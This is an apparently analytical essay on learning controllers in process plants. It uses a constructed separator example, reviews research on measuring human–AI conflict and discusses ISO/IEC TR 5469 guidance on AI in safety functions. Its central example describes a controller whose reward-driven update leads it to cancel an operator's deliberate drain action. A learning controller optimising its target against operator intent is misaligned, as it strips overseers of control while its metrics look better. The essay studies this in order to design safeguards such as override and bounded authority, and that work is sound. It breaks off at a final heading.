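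The following example is constructed and does not describe a real plant. A separator has a cross-section of 2 square metres and a target level of 0.5 metres, with an alarm at 0.7 and a trip at 0.9. Inflow and outflow are equal. The operator expects a slug of liquid in 20 minutes and wants the level 10 centimetres lower before it arrives, so opens the drain and raises the outflow by 0.02 cubic metres a minute. The controller offsets a share *k* of this by partly closing the main outlet. The level then falls at

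(1 − *k*) × 0.02 / 2 metres per minute.

| Share of the drain flow offset | Cut in main outlet flow (m³/min) | Fall in level (m/min) | Time to fall 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.010 | 10 minutes |
| Half | 0.010 | 0.005 | 20 minutes |
| Nine-tenths | 0.018 | 0.001 | 100 minutes |
| All | 0.020 | 0 | Never |

With a real controller the share would change as the level moved, but a constant share keeps the arithmetic simple.

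On Monday the controller offsets half the drain flow, and the level reaches 0.4 metres just in time. That night a program updates the controller, using a reward that is highest when the level is on target. The day's data include a 10-centimetre dip that began when the drain opened. Cutting the main outlet by the full drain flow would have prevented the dip, so the update moves the controller towards doing that. On Tuesday the operator expects another slug and opens the drain again, but the level does not change.

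The hardware, code and sensors all worked as designed, and the usual measure of control quality improved. Gil and colleagues measure accuracy by adding up the gap between reading and target over time. This total fell from 1 metre-minute on Monday, when the gap averaged 0.05 metres over the 20 minutes, to zero on Tuesday. An engineer who checked only this total would conclude that the update had succeeded.

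The process readings would have been identical if the operator had opened the drain by mistake. In that case, the controller would have been right to cancel the drain's effect, because doing so would stop gas from escaping through the liquid outlet. To distinguish a mistake from a decision, the controller needs information from outside these readings, such as a signal from a button that the operator presses to confirm that the draining is deliberate.

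The safety instrumented system (SIS) still closes the inlet at 0.9 metres, whatever the controller has learned. Suppose each slug brings 0.9 cubic metres more liquid than the outlet and the drain together can remove, enough to raise the level by 0.45 metres. On Monday the level rises from 0.4 to 0.85 metres, which sets off the alarm but not the trip. On Tuesday it starts at 0.5 metres and reaches 0.9, so the SIS closes the inlet, which stops production but keeps the vessel from overflowing.

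The update has therefore taken away the operator's control of the level but left the SIS intact. It has also caused a demand on the SIS that the operator was trying to prevent. If the plant's safety analysis credits an alarm response that uses the same drain, that credit is lost too. On a day without a slug, there would be no demand and perhaps no sign of the change except an operator's complaint that the drain does not work.

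### Limited authority and a manual mode

Many process engineers would say this problem has a familiar solution, because what a controller has learned should not matter much if the operator can switch it to manual. Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026) that AI can support control if its authority is "bounded, monitored, validated, and overridable". He would also bar it from changing trip settings or bypassing safeguards. In his view, risk depends on what a system has the authority to do as well as its capability.

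This works on the separator. In manual mode the main outlet stays where it is, so the drain has its full effect and the level falls 10 centimetres in ten minutes. Experience at Yokkaichi supports the same view. The AI there keeps the level within about 5% of its target. Staff can stop it, but operators who once wanted to do so have come to trust it. This account comes from the vendor and its customer, ENEOS, but ENEOS probably would not have kept the controller in routine use if disagreements had been frequent and serious.

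A limit on the controller's authority helps only if it allows the controller less effect than the operator's action has. If fixed logic lets the controller cut the main outlet by at most 0.01 cubic metres a minute, the open drain will lower the level by at least 0.005 metres a minute, whatever the controller learns. If the limit is 0.05 cubic metres a minute, the controller can cancel the drain completely without exceeding it. The range of 0 to 10 litres a minute at Almería is of little use here because it is just the physical range of the equipment.

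However, a tight limit can prevent the controller from holding the level steady. If the inflow dropped by 0.05 cubic metres a minute, a controller that could cut the outflow by only 0.01 would let the level fall by 2 centimetres a minute. The tight limit should therefore apply only while the drain is open, which requires a signal from the drain valve.

The operator could also lower the controller's target to 0.4 metres and let the controller bring the level down. This is easy with a PID controller, which accepts any target. A learning controller may not respond reliably, because standard reinforcement learning trains for a single fixed objective. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* explains that a controller needs the target as an extra input during training if it must follow different targets.

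Manual mode helps only if the operator notices in time that the controller is the obstacle. A level that doesn't fall after the drain opens could also mean a blocked drain or a stuck gauge. In the example, lowering the level takes 10 minutes in manual and the slug is 20 minutes away, so the operator has 10 minutes to identify the cause and switch. Operators also need standing permission to switch, because phone calls like those at Yokkaichi would use up some of those 10 minutes.

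Operators must then be able to run the process themselves. The ordinary control system at Yokkaichi had never been able to control the two valves automatically, so stopping the AI presumably means setting them by hand again. Staff there say that a person cannot operate both at once, as the AI does. Honeywell expects its agents to let less experienced operators run plants as veterans would, according to Hydrocarbon Processing. Those operators would have the most difficulty with manual control in the situations that most require it.

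The switch has to release every valve that could counteract the operator. If several agents control the same process, as at Fadhili, stopping only one might leave the others compensating for the operator's actions.

The controller should also stay off until a person turns it back on. In the heating network that Lademann and colleagues describe, fixed rules take over if a storage tank's temperature leaves its permitted range, and the AI resumes automatically once the temperature returns to that range. This is reasonable when no person has intervened. On the separator, a controller that resumed by itself after a manual override could refill the vessel before the slug arrived, much as MCAS pushed the nose down again after the pilots had trimmed. Engineers would also need to keep data from manual periods out of the nightly update, or check what the controller learns from that data, because otherwise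 each override could make the next conflict worse.

A plant with a frozen controller can check these conditions before start-up and rely on the results until it installs a new version. If the controller is updated nightly, the plant could automatically run the drain test in a simulator each night and keep the old version whenever the simulated level fell by less than 0.005 metres a minute. The test would cover only the operator actions that somebody had thought to include.

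## Research since 2022 on measuring and resolving human–AI conflict

A nightly drain test covers only the operator actions that somebody thought to include. A continuous measure of how much the operator and the controller disagree could in principle catch the others, and one research group has tried to build one. He Wen began the work as a doctoral student at Memorial University of Newfoundland under Faisal Khan, who now heads the chemical engineering department at Texas A&M University. Wen, Khan and colleagues published three journal articles on it in 2022 and 2023. They argue that conflict between a person and an automatic system is a distinct risk, and that engineers overlook it because they look for the fault that usually accompanies it.

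### Three differences and a risk score

Wen's introductory paper gives each kind of conflict its own measure. The observation difference is the controller's reading minus the operator's:

x_A − x_H

The distance *d* is the size of this difference. If the two parties observe several quantities, such as level and pressure, *d* is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The action difference is calculated the same way, using the control actions each party wants instead of readings.

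Interpretations are harder to subtract, so Wen lists the possible states of the plant, has the controller give each one a probability, and assumes that the operator picks one. The distance *d* between the two interpretations is the cross-entropy, which machine-learning engineers use to score predictions. When the operator is certain of one state, *d* equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the controller gives that state. If the operator is sure that the level is normal, *d* is 0.11 when the controller gives that a 90% chance and 2.30 when the chance is 10%.

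The severity of a conflict is then

S = e^d − 1,

which is zero when the parties agree and grows faster and faster as they move apart. Wen also assumes a probability P that rises from 0, when there is no difference, to 1 at some maximum distance, along a curve taken from the beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The risk is P × S.

These words have unusual meanings here. In a layer-of-protection analysis, risk combines how often an accident happens with how bad it is. In Wen's formula, both readings are known and the gap between them is certain, so P can only grade the gap's size. S also depends only on the gap, so a given difference in level scores the same whether the vessel holds water or explosive gas. A plant therefore cannot compare the result with the accident frequency it tolerates, or use it to choose a safety integrity level (SIL). The result is an index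 of disagreement, which could still be useful as an alarm if it gives sensible values, since an alarm does not have to be a probability.

### The same gap in different units

Suppose the separator's transmitter reads 0.62 metres and the operator reads 0.50 metres on a gauge. The table gives the severity of this disagreement under several ways of expressing *d*. The last three rows divide the gap by a reference length.

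| How *d* is expressed | *d* | Severity, e^d − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Metres | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Feet | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Centimetres | 12 | about 163,000 |
| Share of the vessel's height (1 m) | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Share of the distance from target to trip (0.4 m) | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Multiples of the level's normal scatter (1 cm) | 12 | about 163,000 |

The severity depends on the choice of unit. Dividing by a reference length removes that dependence, but someone has to choose the length, and that choice matters just as much. The distance to the trip point seems best because it ties the score to something dangerous. Scaling matters even more when *d* combines several quantities. For example, a pressure difference of half a bar is 50,000 pascals, which makes any difference in level negligible.

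The analyst is also free to choose the probability curve. In one study in Wen's thesis, the assumed curve amounts to P = (d/d_max)^(1/20). With a maximum distance of one metre, the 12-centimetre gap has a probability of 0.90 and a risk of 0.115. A straight line from 0 to 1 would give a probability of 0.12 and a risk of 0.015. Wen has no record of real conflicts to help decide between the two curves.

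### Conflicts on a simulated separator

The first study, from 2022, used the one-metre separator described earlier. A PID controller represented the automatic system, and a proportional controller, which reacts only to the current gap between reading and target, represented the operator. The level normally varied around 0.5 metres with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Wen treated a difference of more than one standard deviation between the two readings as a conflict, then introduced three transmitter faults.

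| Conflict | Start | Turning point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter shows a rising level, operator sees a normal one | 600 s | Operator flushes the transmitter at 800 s | Readings agree at 900 s |
| Both see the level fall, by different amounts; the controller opens the inlet valve and the operator holds it back | 1,300 s | Operator resets the transmitter at 1,600 s | Normal at 1,700 s |
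| Transmitter shows a rising level, operator sees a falling one; they move the inlet valve in opposite directions | 2,060 s | None | Valve fails at 2,500 s, vessel overflows at 2,520 s |

Wen fitted straight lines to the gap and used their slopes to tell whether a conflict was diverging (the gap was growing) or converging (the gap was shrinking). In the first conflict, the gap grew by about half a millimetre a second until the operator flushed the transmitter. Both conflicts that ended well began to converge when the operator corrected the instrument, so neither required settling a difference of opinion.

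In the third conflict, the risk score rose from 0.09 at 2,030 seconds to 0.50 at 2,060 and 0.77 at 2,080, when the readings were about 5 centimetres apart. Wen concludes that the operator had too little time left to respond, but the vessel did not overflow until 440 seconds after the last of these scores. The score's advantage over ordinary alarms was also small, because the gap between the readings crossed its limit only 30 seconds before the controller raised its own alarm.

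Even that head start comes with frequent false alarms. If the differences follow a normal distribution, as Wen assumes, they exceed one standard deviation 32% of the time when nothing is wrong. Wen sees this as evidence that conflicts are more sensitive than faults, but operators who already have too many alarms would probably find it another nuisance.

Wen calculated the severity in this study from the probability alone, with a formula equivalent to 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10), rather than as e^d − 1. A disagreement of 10 centimetres would score 0.99, almost the same as the 1.00 just before the overflow. Wen also attributes the valve's failure to the opposed commands, but the equations for the separator do not model valve wear, so the failure seems to have been scripted. The simulation illustrates what could follow from a conflict but provides no evidence that conflicts break valves.

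A second separator study, from 2023, produced the interpretation conflict in which the operator misread the effects of a logic error. Wen first added measurement errors and a sensor fault. From 2,001 seconds, the logic error made the controller's sensitivity to the level, normally 0.2, jump around between 0 and 10. Wen simulated the operator's misunderstanding by raising the operator's sensitivity from 0.2 to 1. A confused person might react five times as strongly to the same reading, but the simulation omits nearly every other response, such as suspecting the wrong instrument or waiting.

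When the logic error began, the distance was 0.000023, about 0.006% of its maximum of 0.36. The assumed curve converted this to a probability of 0.62. Multiplying that by a severity of 2.46, from another formula, gave a risk of 1.52, well above the 0.5 at which Wen recommends action. A straight line would have given a probability of 0.00006, so the warning came almost entirely from the shape of the curve.

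The maximum of 0.36 is also odd, because the software, rather than any property of the separator, seems to have set the scale. In theory, the cross-entropy between two certain and opposite answers is infinite. Wen's maximum for a list with one entry is 36.04, which is −ln(2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶), and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ is the rounding precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. For the list with 100 entries, the maximum is 36.04 divided by 100, or 0.36.

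### A stirred-tank reactor

Wen's other simulated plant was a continuous stirred-tank reactor, in which chemicals flow through a stirred vessel while coolant in a surrounding jacket controls the temperature. It had a more advanced controller, model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the process to calculate several moves ahead and chooses the best ones within fixed limits. The controller adjusted the coolant temperature between 276 and 322 kelvins to hold the reagent concentration at 2 kilomoles per cubic metre.

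In one run, a false signal pushed the coolant temperature up by 0.1 kelvin per second from 200 seconds onward. The controller compensated until it reached its lower limit at 430 seconds. The concentration stayed normal until then but fell to 1.36 by 660 seconds, while the reactor heated from about 373 to 384 kelvins. The risk score rose from 3.3 at 257 seconds to 425 at 500 seconds. Wen measured severity as the square of the coolant's deviation from its normal temperature, so the same conflict would score 3.24 times as high in degrees Fahrenheit.

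In another run, the concentration sensor's reading drifted steadily upward. The controller raised the coolant temperature to its upper limit by 520 seconds while the operator tried to lower it, and the conflict lasted until the run ended at 1,000 seconds.

Wen presents these disturbances as cyberattacks and suggests suspecting an attack once the risk passes half its maximum. However, the separator's logic error would also have met that test, with a risk of 1.52 out of a maximum of about 2.7.

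In the run most relevant to a plant with a learning controller, the target itself changed from 2 to 2.5. The controller cooled the reactor and held the concentration steady at 2.5. When the operator tried to raise the coolant temperature again, the controller quickly reversed the change. All the instruments were right and the controller followed its target, but the operator had a different goal. The same conflict would arise if an engineer changed the target to save energy and forgot to tell the control room.

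Wen recorded this as an observation conflict with a difference of 0.5, because "human observation" in this study can also mean what the operator expects. That seems to be the wrong category, since the operator and the controller would both have read the concentration as 2.5.

### Whether conflict is a new kind of risk

Wen calls human–AI conflict a "unique and emerging risk" that engineers need to distinguish from faults and failures. The algebra in the same paper makes this hard to accept. It describes each party's reading as the normal value x_N plus whatever has gone wrong:

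- controller: x_A = x_N + sensor fault + cyberattack
- operator: x_H = x_N + human error + sabotage

Subtracting one from the other removes x_N and leaves

x_A − x_H = sensor fault + cyberattack − human error − sabotage.

Safety and security engineers have names and methods for all four terms. If all four are zero, the difference is zero, so the formula gives an observation conflict only when something has gone wrong. Two errors can also cancel. If the transmitter reads 12 centimetres too high and the operator misreads the gauge by the same amount, the formula gives no conflict, although both readings are wrong.

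The thesis goes further and states that "the essence of conflict is still a fault". The ways it lists for people to resolve a conflict include familiar maintenance tasks such as restoring power, correcting the wiring, recalibrating, repairing and replacing.

A better argument for Wen's position is that familiar causes can combine in unfamiliar ways. In the third separator conflict, the controller would have kept closing the inlet if left alone, so an engineer who studied only the transmitter would have expected the vessel to run low. It overflowed after the operator's correct response and the controller's wrong one both acted on the same valve. Even if the valve's failure was scripted, this is a good reason to analyse the operator and controller together.

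But other engineers were already doing that. Wen's literature review traces automation surprise and mode confusion through decades of aviation research, and Leveson's STPA includes a direct check for conflicting control actions. The group applied this to process plants and tried to quantify it. The quantification is the weaker part, because the three simulation studies each use a different severity formula, none of them e^d − 1, so their scores of 1.00, 1.52 and 425 cannot be compared.

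The group's broad use of "AI" also makes the risk look newer than it is. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* counts the basic process control system (BPCS), alarms, the safety instrumented system (SIS) and emergency shutdown as AI. By that definition, a SIS closing an inlet that an operator wants open is a human–AI conflict, even though the standards intend the SIS to do this. The same paper describes machine-learning controllers as still on trial in industry. The simulated controllers did not learn while they ran, so the results provide little evidence about what learning adds.

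*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) makes more modest claims. It identifies the clash between an operator's intent and a machine's goals as a source of unpredictable behaviour, and proposes a method for analysing failures specific to autonomous systems, to be used alongside human factors and system safety engineering. Conflict analysis on a plant should have roughly the same supplementary role.

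*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies STPA to AI systems and finds that the main concepts carry over, but that analysts have to allow for components whose role changes. In one of its cases, physicians had to use an early alert system nominally meant to support their decisions. Once its use was compulsory, the system constrained those decisions and in effect became a controller. The same would happen in a plant that required operators to follow a dashboard's recommendations. If an operator disagreed but complied, there would be no action difference, so Wen's measure would miss the disagreement.

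### When both parties read the same level

Suppose the operator and the controller both correctly read 0.50 metres when the operator opens the drain to make room for a slug of liquid. The observation difference is zero, and so is the severity. Wen also assumes that without noise (faults, errors and misunderstandings), the two parties interpret the plant identically and act identically, which would make the drain-valve conflict impossible.

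The action difference, *d*, does register the conflict. The operator wants the main outlet left alone, and the controller cuts its flow by, say, 0.02 cubic metres a minute, so *d* is 0.02. (In litres a minute, *d* is 20 and the severity is 485 million.) But the thesis requires a confirmed fault, which on this separator means a reading outside 0.47 to 0.53 metres. A controller that cancels the drain completely keeps the level at 0.50 metres. The conflict is therefore less likely to count when the controller resists the operator more effectively.

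A sensible fix would drop that condition and keep the action difference. A plant could record this difference without assuming what the operator thinks, using only the positions of the two valves and the direction in which each one moves the level. The log of opposed valve movements would not show who was right, but someone could ask the operator about them.

Differences of interpretation are harder to log, and they may become more common. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Abnormal Situation Management*, Wheatley expects operators to find it increasingly difficult to tell changes in the process from the AI's responses to them. On the separator, the operator and the controller would both have accurate readings of a drop in outlet flow, but the operator might suspect a blockage, unaware that the controller had closed the valve because of the open drain.

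Psychologists have started to study disagreements in which neither side is faulty. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, call these "reasonable disagreements" and argue that definitions of conflict based on control inputs may not capture conflicts of judgement. In their theory, the nature of a conflict depends on how the person sees the AI. If the person sees it as a tool, the dispute is technical and can be settled by examining the evidence and the method of analysis. If the person sees it more as a colleague, the dispute can become personal, and settling it takes trust and social skills. Most plant controllers fall into the tool category. Matthews and colleagues describe the theory as preliminary because there is little evidence yet about humanlike conflicts with AI.

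In the psychologists' theory, a reasonable disagreement also requires that both sides can justify their analysis and communicate about the dispute, but a level controller can do neither. The drain-valve conflict therefore does not fit either body of work, because Wen's formulas are meant to detect something that has gone wrong and the psychologists' theory applies to parties who can discuss their dispute.

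Most of what Wen measured was the effect of faults that engineers already look for. The rest was differences in interpretation or goals between parties that were both working properly. Neither looks like a new cause of accidents, but a hazard analysis organised around failures can easily leave out the differences, and a controller that learns in service can create them after the analysis is finished.

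### Deciding who should prevail

When the operator and the controller disagree, someone or something must decide whose action takes effect. Wen's introductory paper argues that people should not have to yield to AI, because AI makes no value judgements. It also suggests referring disputes to a person outside the human–AI system. That might work when a slug is 20 minutes away and a shift supervisor is in the next room, but it would not have helped the pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, who had much less time.

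The thesis adds that once somebody has confirmed a sensor fault, the operator should clearly have priority and the system should be able to switch to manual. This is good advice, but it applies only after the hard part, which is working out which party has the wrong reading.

Wen and Khan's 2024 model adapts the ways people resolve conflicts with each other to conflicts with AI. It combines them with a mathematical model that quantifies the risk and identifies strategies for minimising it. They applied it to a two-phase separator as well. The thesis had already listed five strategies from research on human conflict. The examples below illustrate how a level controller might follow each one when an operator opens the drain.

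| Strategy | Possible response of the level controller |
|---|---|
| Competition | Close the outlet until the level stops falling |
| Accommodation | Leave the outlet where it is |
| Compromise | Offset half of the drain flow |
| Avoidance | Switch to manual and alert the operator |
| Collaboration | Ask the operator for a new target and help to reach it |

The best response depends on why the drain is open. Accommodation is right if the operator is preparing for a slug, but competition is safer if the operator has forgotten to close the valve. Compromise is slow in the first case and only delays the danger in the second. No fixed ranking of the five responses suits both cases, so a resolution rule would also need a signal from the operator that the draining is deliberate.

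Minimising risk is also a questionable aim if the risk depends on distance, as it does in Wen's earlier work. The quickest way to reduce the distance is for one party to adopt the other's view. In the third separator conflict, the operator could have brought the score to zero by believing the faulty transmitter. The controller would then have kept closing the inlet with the operator's approval.

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, report that bad AI predictions tend to make human experts perform worse. An operator's disagreement may be the only sign that a controller's reading is wrong. A rule for handling such disagreements would do better to keep them open, hold the plant in a safe condition, and prompt someone to check a third instrument. If the readings agree but the goals differ, the check would be to ask the operator.

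Khan has since placed conflict within a wider programme called intelligence augmentation, in which AI supports human decisions instead of replacing them. Texas A&M University's *Artificial + human intelligence merge in the world of process safety systems* lists conflict between AI and human decisions among the risks of that approach, along with human error in feedback, biased judgement and unreliable systems. Treating conflict as one of several practical problems is easier to defend than treating it as a unique risk.

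### Experiments with people

Wen's simulations had no human participants. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, put 47 people in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant to handle various upsets, some with AI support and some without. The AI combined reinforcement learning with a causal model that experts had helped build. It detected deviations and recommended responses, down to specific values. The researchers collected questionnaires, process logs, smartwatch data and eye movements. They report that the support helped people make decisions, lowered their perceived workload and improved their situational awareness.

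The experiment tested advice, which people can ignore. Matthews and colleagues observe that operators commonly resolve conflicts with automation this way, by neglecting the system and relying on their own judgement. Neglect does not resolve the conflict when the system can act on its own, because the controller will still close the outlet even if the operator at the drain valve ignores it.

Abbas and colleagues also propose a version that would ask for the operator's approval to take over the recovery from an upset when it predicts that the operator is likely to fail. Researchers studying that version could observe action conflicts directly, for instance when an operator refuses the request, or approves it and then reverses the decision.

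They cite another experiment that could help improve Wen's simulations. Researchers used eye-tracking data to build a model of a control room operator, and compared it with 11 participants who had to deal with a disturbance. The model followed the trends, diagnosed the cause and took the necessary action, and its performance broadly matched the participants'. Replacing Wen's proportional controller with a similar model would give the simulated operator at least a basic ability to work out what is happening.

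Researchers could study the drain-valve conflict itself by giving operators, but not the controller, a reason to lower the level, such as a pipeline schedule. They could then measure how long operators take to notice that the controller is closing the outlet. In the example of the approaching slug, an operator has ten minutes to notice.

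## ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024: guidance on AI in safety functions

The standards bodies' rules for safety software gave little help to anyone who wanted to use machine learning. ISO and IEC's first joint guidance on this was *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a 73-page technical report published in January 2024 and usually called TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged that June. A technical report sets no requirements, so a company can use TR 5469 to support a safety argument but cannot comply with it. The joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, prepared the report, whereas SC 65A is responsible for IEC 61508 and IEC 61511.

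The stated reason for TR 5469 was that established functional safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it. The report does not name those standards, but the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 had such a ban for certain logic solvers. *AI at work* (2021) had already found that IEC 61508 did not cover the specifics of AI systems, "let alone learning systems". *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) discussed how to cope with that standard's "rules against artificial intelligence". That phrase overstates the single entry on AI fault correction in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, but systems under the standard are expected to be predictable.

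ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI tools for designing safety functions. The separator is an example of the second category, since a conventional trip protects a vessel that a learning controller runs. Most of the guidance, however, is about AI inside safety functions and AI design tools.

### Technology classes and usage levels

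TR 5469 sorts uses of AI on a grid. One axis is the technology class, which grades how far existing safety standards can assure an AI technique:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review it using existing standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that make up the difference.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of additional methods that would be.

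A simple linear rule with weights chosen by an engineer is in class I. A rule with learned weights can also be in class I if engineers can analyse and verify the weights afterwards. A deep neural network is more likely to be in class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries that run it are in class I.

The other axis is the usage level, which grades how closely the AI relates to a safety function. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

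| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the separator |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network decides when to close the inlet |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A network checks the trip's transmitter for drift |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes the trip logic |
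| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | An AI tool looks for contradictions in the trip's specification |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A controller changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and behaviour control | A program writes production reports from copied data |

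Together the two axes determine what a developer can do:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards and a suitable set of extra requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

The boundary between classes II and III is the hardest to draw. TR 5469 gives two worked examples, a car's camera network and a warehouse robot's protective stop, and puts both at level A1 and in class II. One problem for the car is how to specify what a pedestrian looks like, and TR 5469 proposes specifying the data instead, including the road types and weather that the images must cover. Two people label each image, and a third labels a random 10%. The examples show that relevant methods exist, but neither gives a failure rate or a safety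 integrity level (SIL) that the methods would justify. A developer could therefore put almost any network in class II by listing enough methods.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, turns this into a sequence of steps. Developers should apply existing standards where they can. Where they cannot, they should justify equivalent principles, and if they cannot do that either, they should restrict the AI to areas that do not affect safety. The last step is more useful than an empty table cell, provided that developers can tell which areas do not affect safety.

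### Learning before service and during it

Two notes to the grid matter more for a learning controller than the classes. At levels A1 to C, the AI may learn only offline, during development, and online learning is possible only at level D. The notes apply by level, so they restrict even a class I technique that engineers fully understand.

A frozen controller meets the offline condition, and so does one that is retrained periodically, if each new version goes through development again before release. The controller of the algae pond in Almería would not meet it at levels A1 to C, because a program updated it every night without anyone approving the result. Although the updates took place after working hours, they were not part of development.

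Elsewhere, TR 5469 is less strict. One passage advises developers to consider adaptive systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C, which implies that they might still use them. An annex on applying IEC 61508's software methods suggests planning for foreseeable changes, including continuous ones, and defining a protocol for changing the model. But that annex covers only class I elements, and TR 5469 describes the grid as an example. The offline condition is therefore best read as the assumption behind the guidance for levels A1 to C, and TR 5469 offers little guidance to a developer who departs from it.

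In its guide, the Institution of Engineering and Technology states more directly that, where machine learning can affect safety, online learning "is not consistent with conventional functional safety standards", because every change requires an impact assessment and renewed verification and validation before the system goes back into operation. The guide also recommends automated tests that check a changed model against the original pass criteria. A plant with nightly updates could probably satisfy both passages by running thorough enough tests and keeping the old version in service until the new one passed, but a controller that updates itself every minute could not.

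### Whether the separator's controller is at level C or D

The learning controller on the separator belongs to the basic process control system (BPCS), so levels A and B do not apply. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that makes a safety system act more or less often. The controller fits this description closely. In the earlier example, a nightly update taught it to cancel the effect of the drain, and the next slug of liquid caused the trip the operator had been trying to prevent. At level C, a frozen version would need the extra requirements for class II, and a version that learned online would fall outside the grid's assumptions.

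A plant owner who wanted online learning might argue for level D instead. The safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own transmitter, logic and valve, and the controller cannot change any of them. The SIS closes the inlet every time the level reaches 0.9 metres. On this argument, "impact on the safety function" means impact on its ability to act, not on how often it has to act.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) rely on a similar reading in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, which describes an AI system that supports operators while a ship refuels with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the system estimates the leak rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds. An independent emergency shutdown acts when the gas reaches its lower flammability limit, about 4% in air. They put the AI at level D because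 the shutdown uses a conventional logic solver, even though it may share sensors with the AI. They also note that level D allows online updating.

But the forecast is meant to let operators act early and avoid the shutdown. If it works, it lowers the demand rate, which is the example given for level C. Flehmig and colleagues have a better case than the separator's owner because their system only advises, and TR 5469 puts aids for human supervisors at "Usage Level C or D". Even so, a forecast can indirectly change how often the shutdown has to act by changing what operators do.

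The argument for level D would also leave level C nearly empty, since almost any AI outside a properly separated safety function would qualify for D. The demand rate is also tied to the safety function, because more than one demand a year can change a trip's SIL without any change to its equipment. The separator's controller, as it stands, is therefore at level C.

Electronic segregation alone could not move the controller to level D, because the controller affects the SIS through the liquid in the vessel. The definition of level D also mentions behaviour control, which is more promising. The fixed rule suggested earlier, which limits how far the outlet can close while the drain is open, would let the operator make room for the slug whatever the controller had learned. To claim level D, the plant would have to show that fixed limits like this prevent the controller from adding demands in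 any way. This might be possible for a controller with one valve, but much harder for several agents running a whole process.

### The driver on black ice

TR 5469 uses the term "supervisor" for a person or a technical function that approves an AI system's decisions or intervenes in critical situations. It warns that a person in this role does not always reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a self-driving car slows down because of black ice. The driver, unaware of the ice, cannot understand why the car slowed down and takes control.

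Nothing has failed in this conflict. The car has detected the ice and responded appropriately, and the driver's action is reasonable given what the driver knows. In Wen's terms, a difference in observation leads to a difference in interpretation and then in action. The example is closer to the drain-valve conflict than anything in the editions of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 discussed so far.

TR 5469 barely addresses decision conflict. The example takes up one sentence, and the report derives no usage level, required property or test from it. The example also covers only the case in which the machine has information that the person lacks. On the separator, the operator knows about the slug and the controller has no information about it, so an explanation from the controller would not help, and the operator would have to explain the decision to the controller instead.

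TR 5469 describes a simulator that lets the human supervisor explore "what if" questions. It could help here by showing an operator, before they open the drain, that the controller would close the outlet and that the level would still be at 0.5 metres in 20 minutes. Engineers could build such a simulator once for a frozen controller, but if the controller learned online, they would have to copy its parameters into the simulator after every update. Otherwise the simulator would predict the behaviour of an older version.

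The guidance on explanations is less useful to a control room. It sensibly warns that too much information can confuse people and that a clear explanation can still be wrong. But its examples of people who might need an explanation are developers, first responders and bystanders, not operators.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology gives people much more attention. Its guide advises designers to consider how operators are likely to think a system works, in both normal and failed states. It also advises them to settle how responsibility for decisions shifts between the person and the machine, and to set clear bounds for handing over control. Because operators of largely autonomous plants get little practice, the guide calls for training in abnormal conditions.

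Including normal states is an important addition, because the separator is in a normal state when its controller cancels the drain. A designer who followed the guide would have a reason to find out what operators expect when they open that valve. But the detailed advice mostly concerns a person taking over from a machine in trouble. It does not explain what should happen when the person and the machine are both working properly and act on the same vessel at once.

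### Keeping the output within safe limits

TR 5469 describes three ways to build a safer system around an AI component. The first is a monitor that switches to a simpler backup when it detects a problem, and the second is a supervision function that keeps the AI's output within safe limits. The third is a set of several AI models whose outputs are combined or put to a vote.

A monitor can look for inputs unlike the training data or for outputs beyond a known boundary. Neither check would reveal the drain-valve conflict, because the level is on target, the flows are ordinary, and the controller partly closes an outlet every day.

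The supervision function is more relevant, but simple limits often work poorly. If fixed logic kept the separator's outlet at least half open, the vessel would drain when the inflow was low. If engineers tightened the limits enough to prevent every problem, the controller would do little more than follow them, and the plant would lose the benefit of learning.

Limits that depend on the state of the process leave the controller more freedom. They also have to allow for delay, because a level does not stop rising the moment somebody corrects a valve. Suppose that the level can rise by at most *r* metres a minute with the outlet closed, and that the outlet takes *t* minutes to open fully. To stay below the trip point at 0.9 metres, the supervision function has to take over before the level *h* reaches

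*h* = 0.9 − *rt*.

If *r* is 0.3 and *t* is half a minute, it has to take over at 0.75 metres. Below that level, the controller can do whatever it has learned. Control engineers use *barrier functions* to derive such boundaries for more complicated systems.

The guarantee in this example holds only if the fully open outlet can carry at least the whole inflow. The slug in the earlier example brought more liquid than the outlet and the drain together could remove, so opening the outlet at 0.75 metres might not have prevented a trip. Like a safety bag, the supervision function does not help the operator until the level nears the limit, unless engineers add a rule about the drain.

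### Drift and exploration

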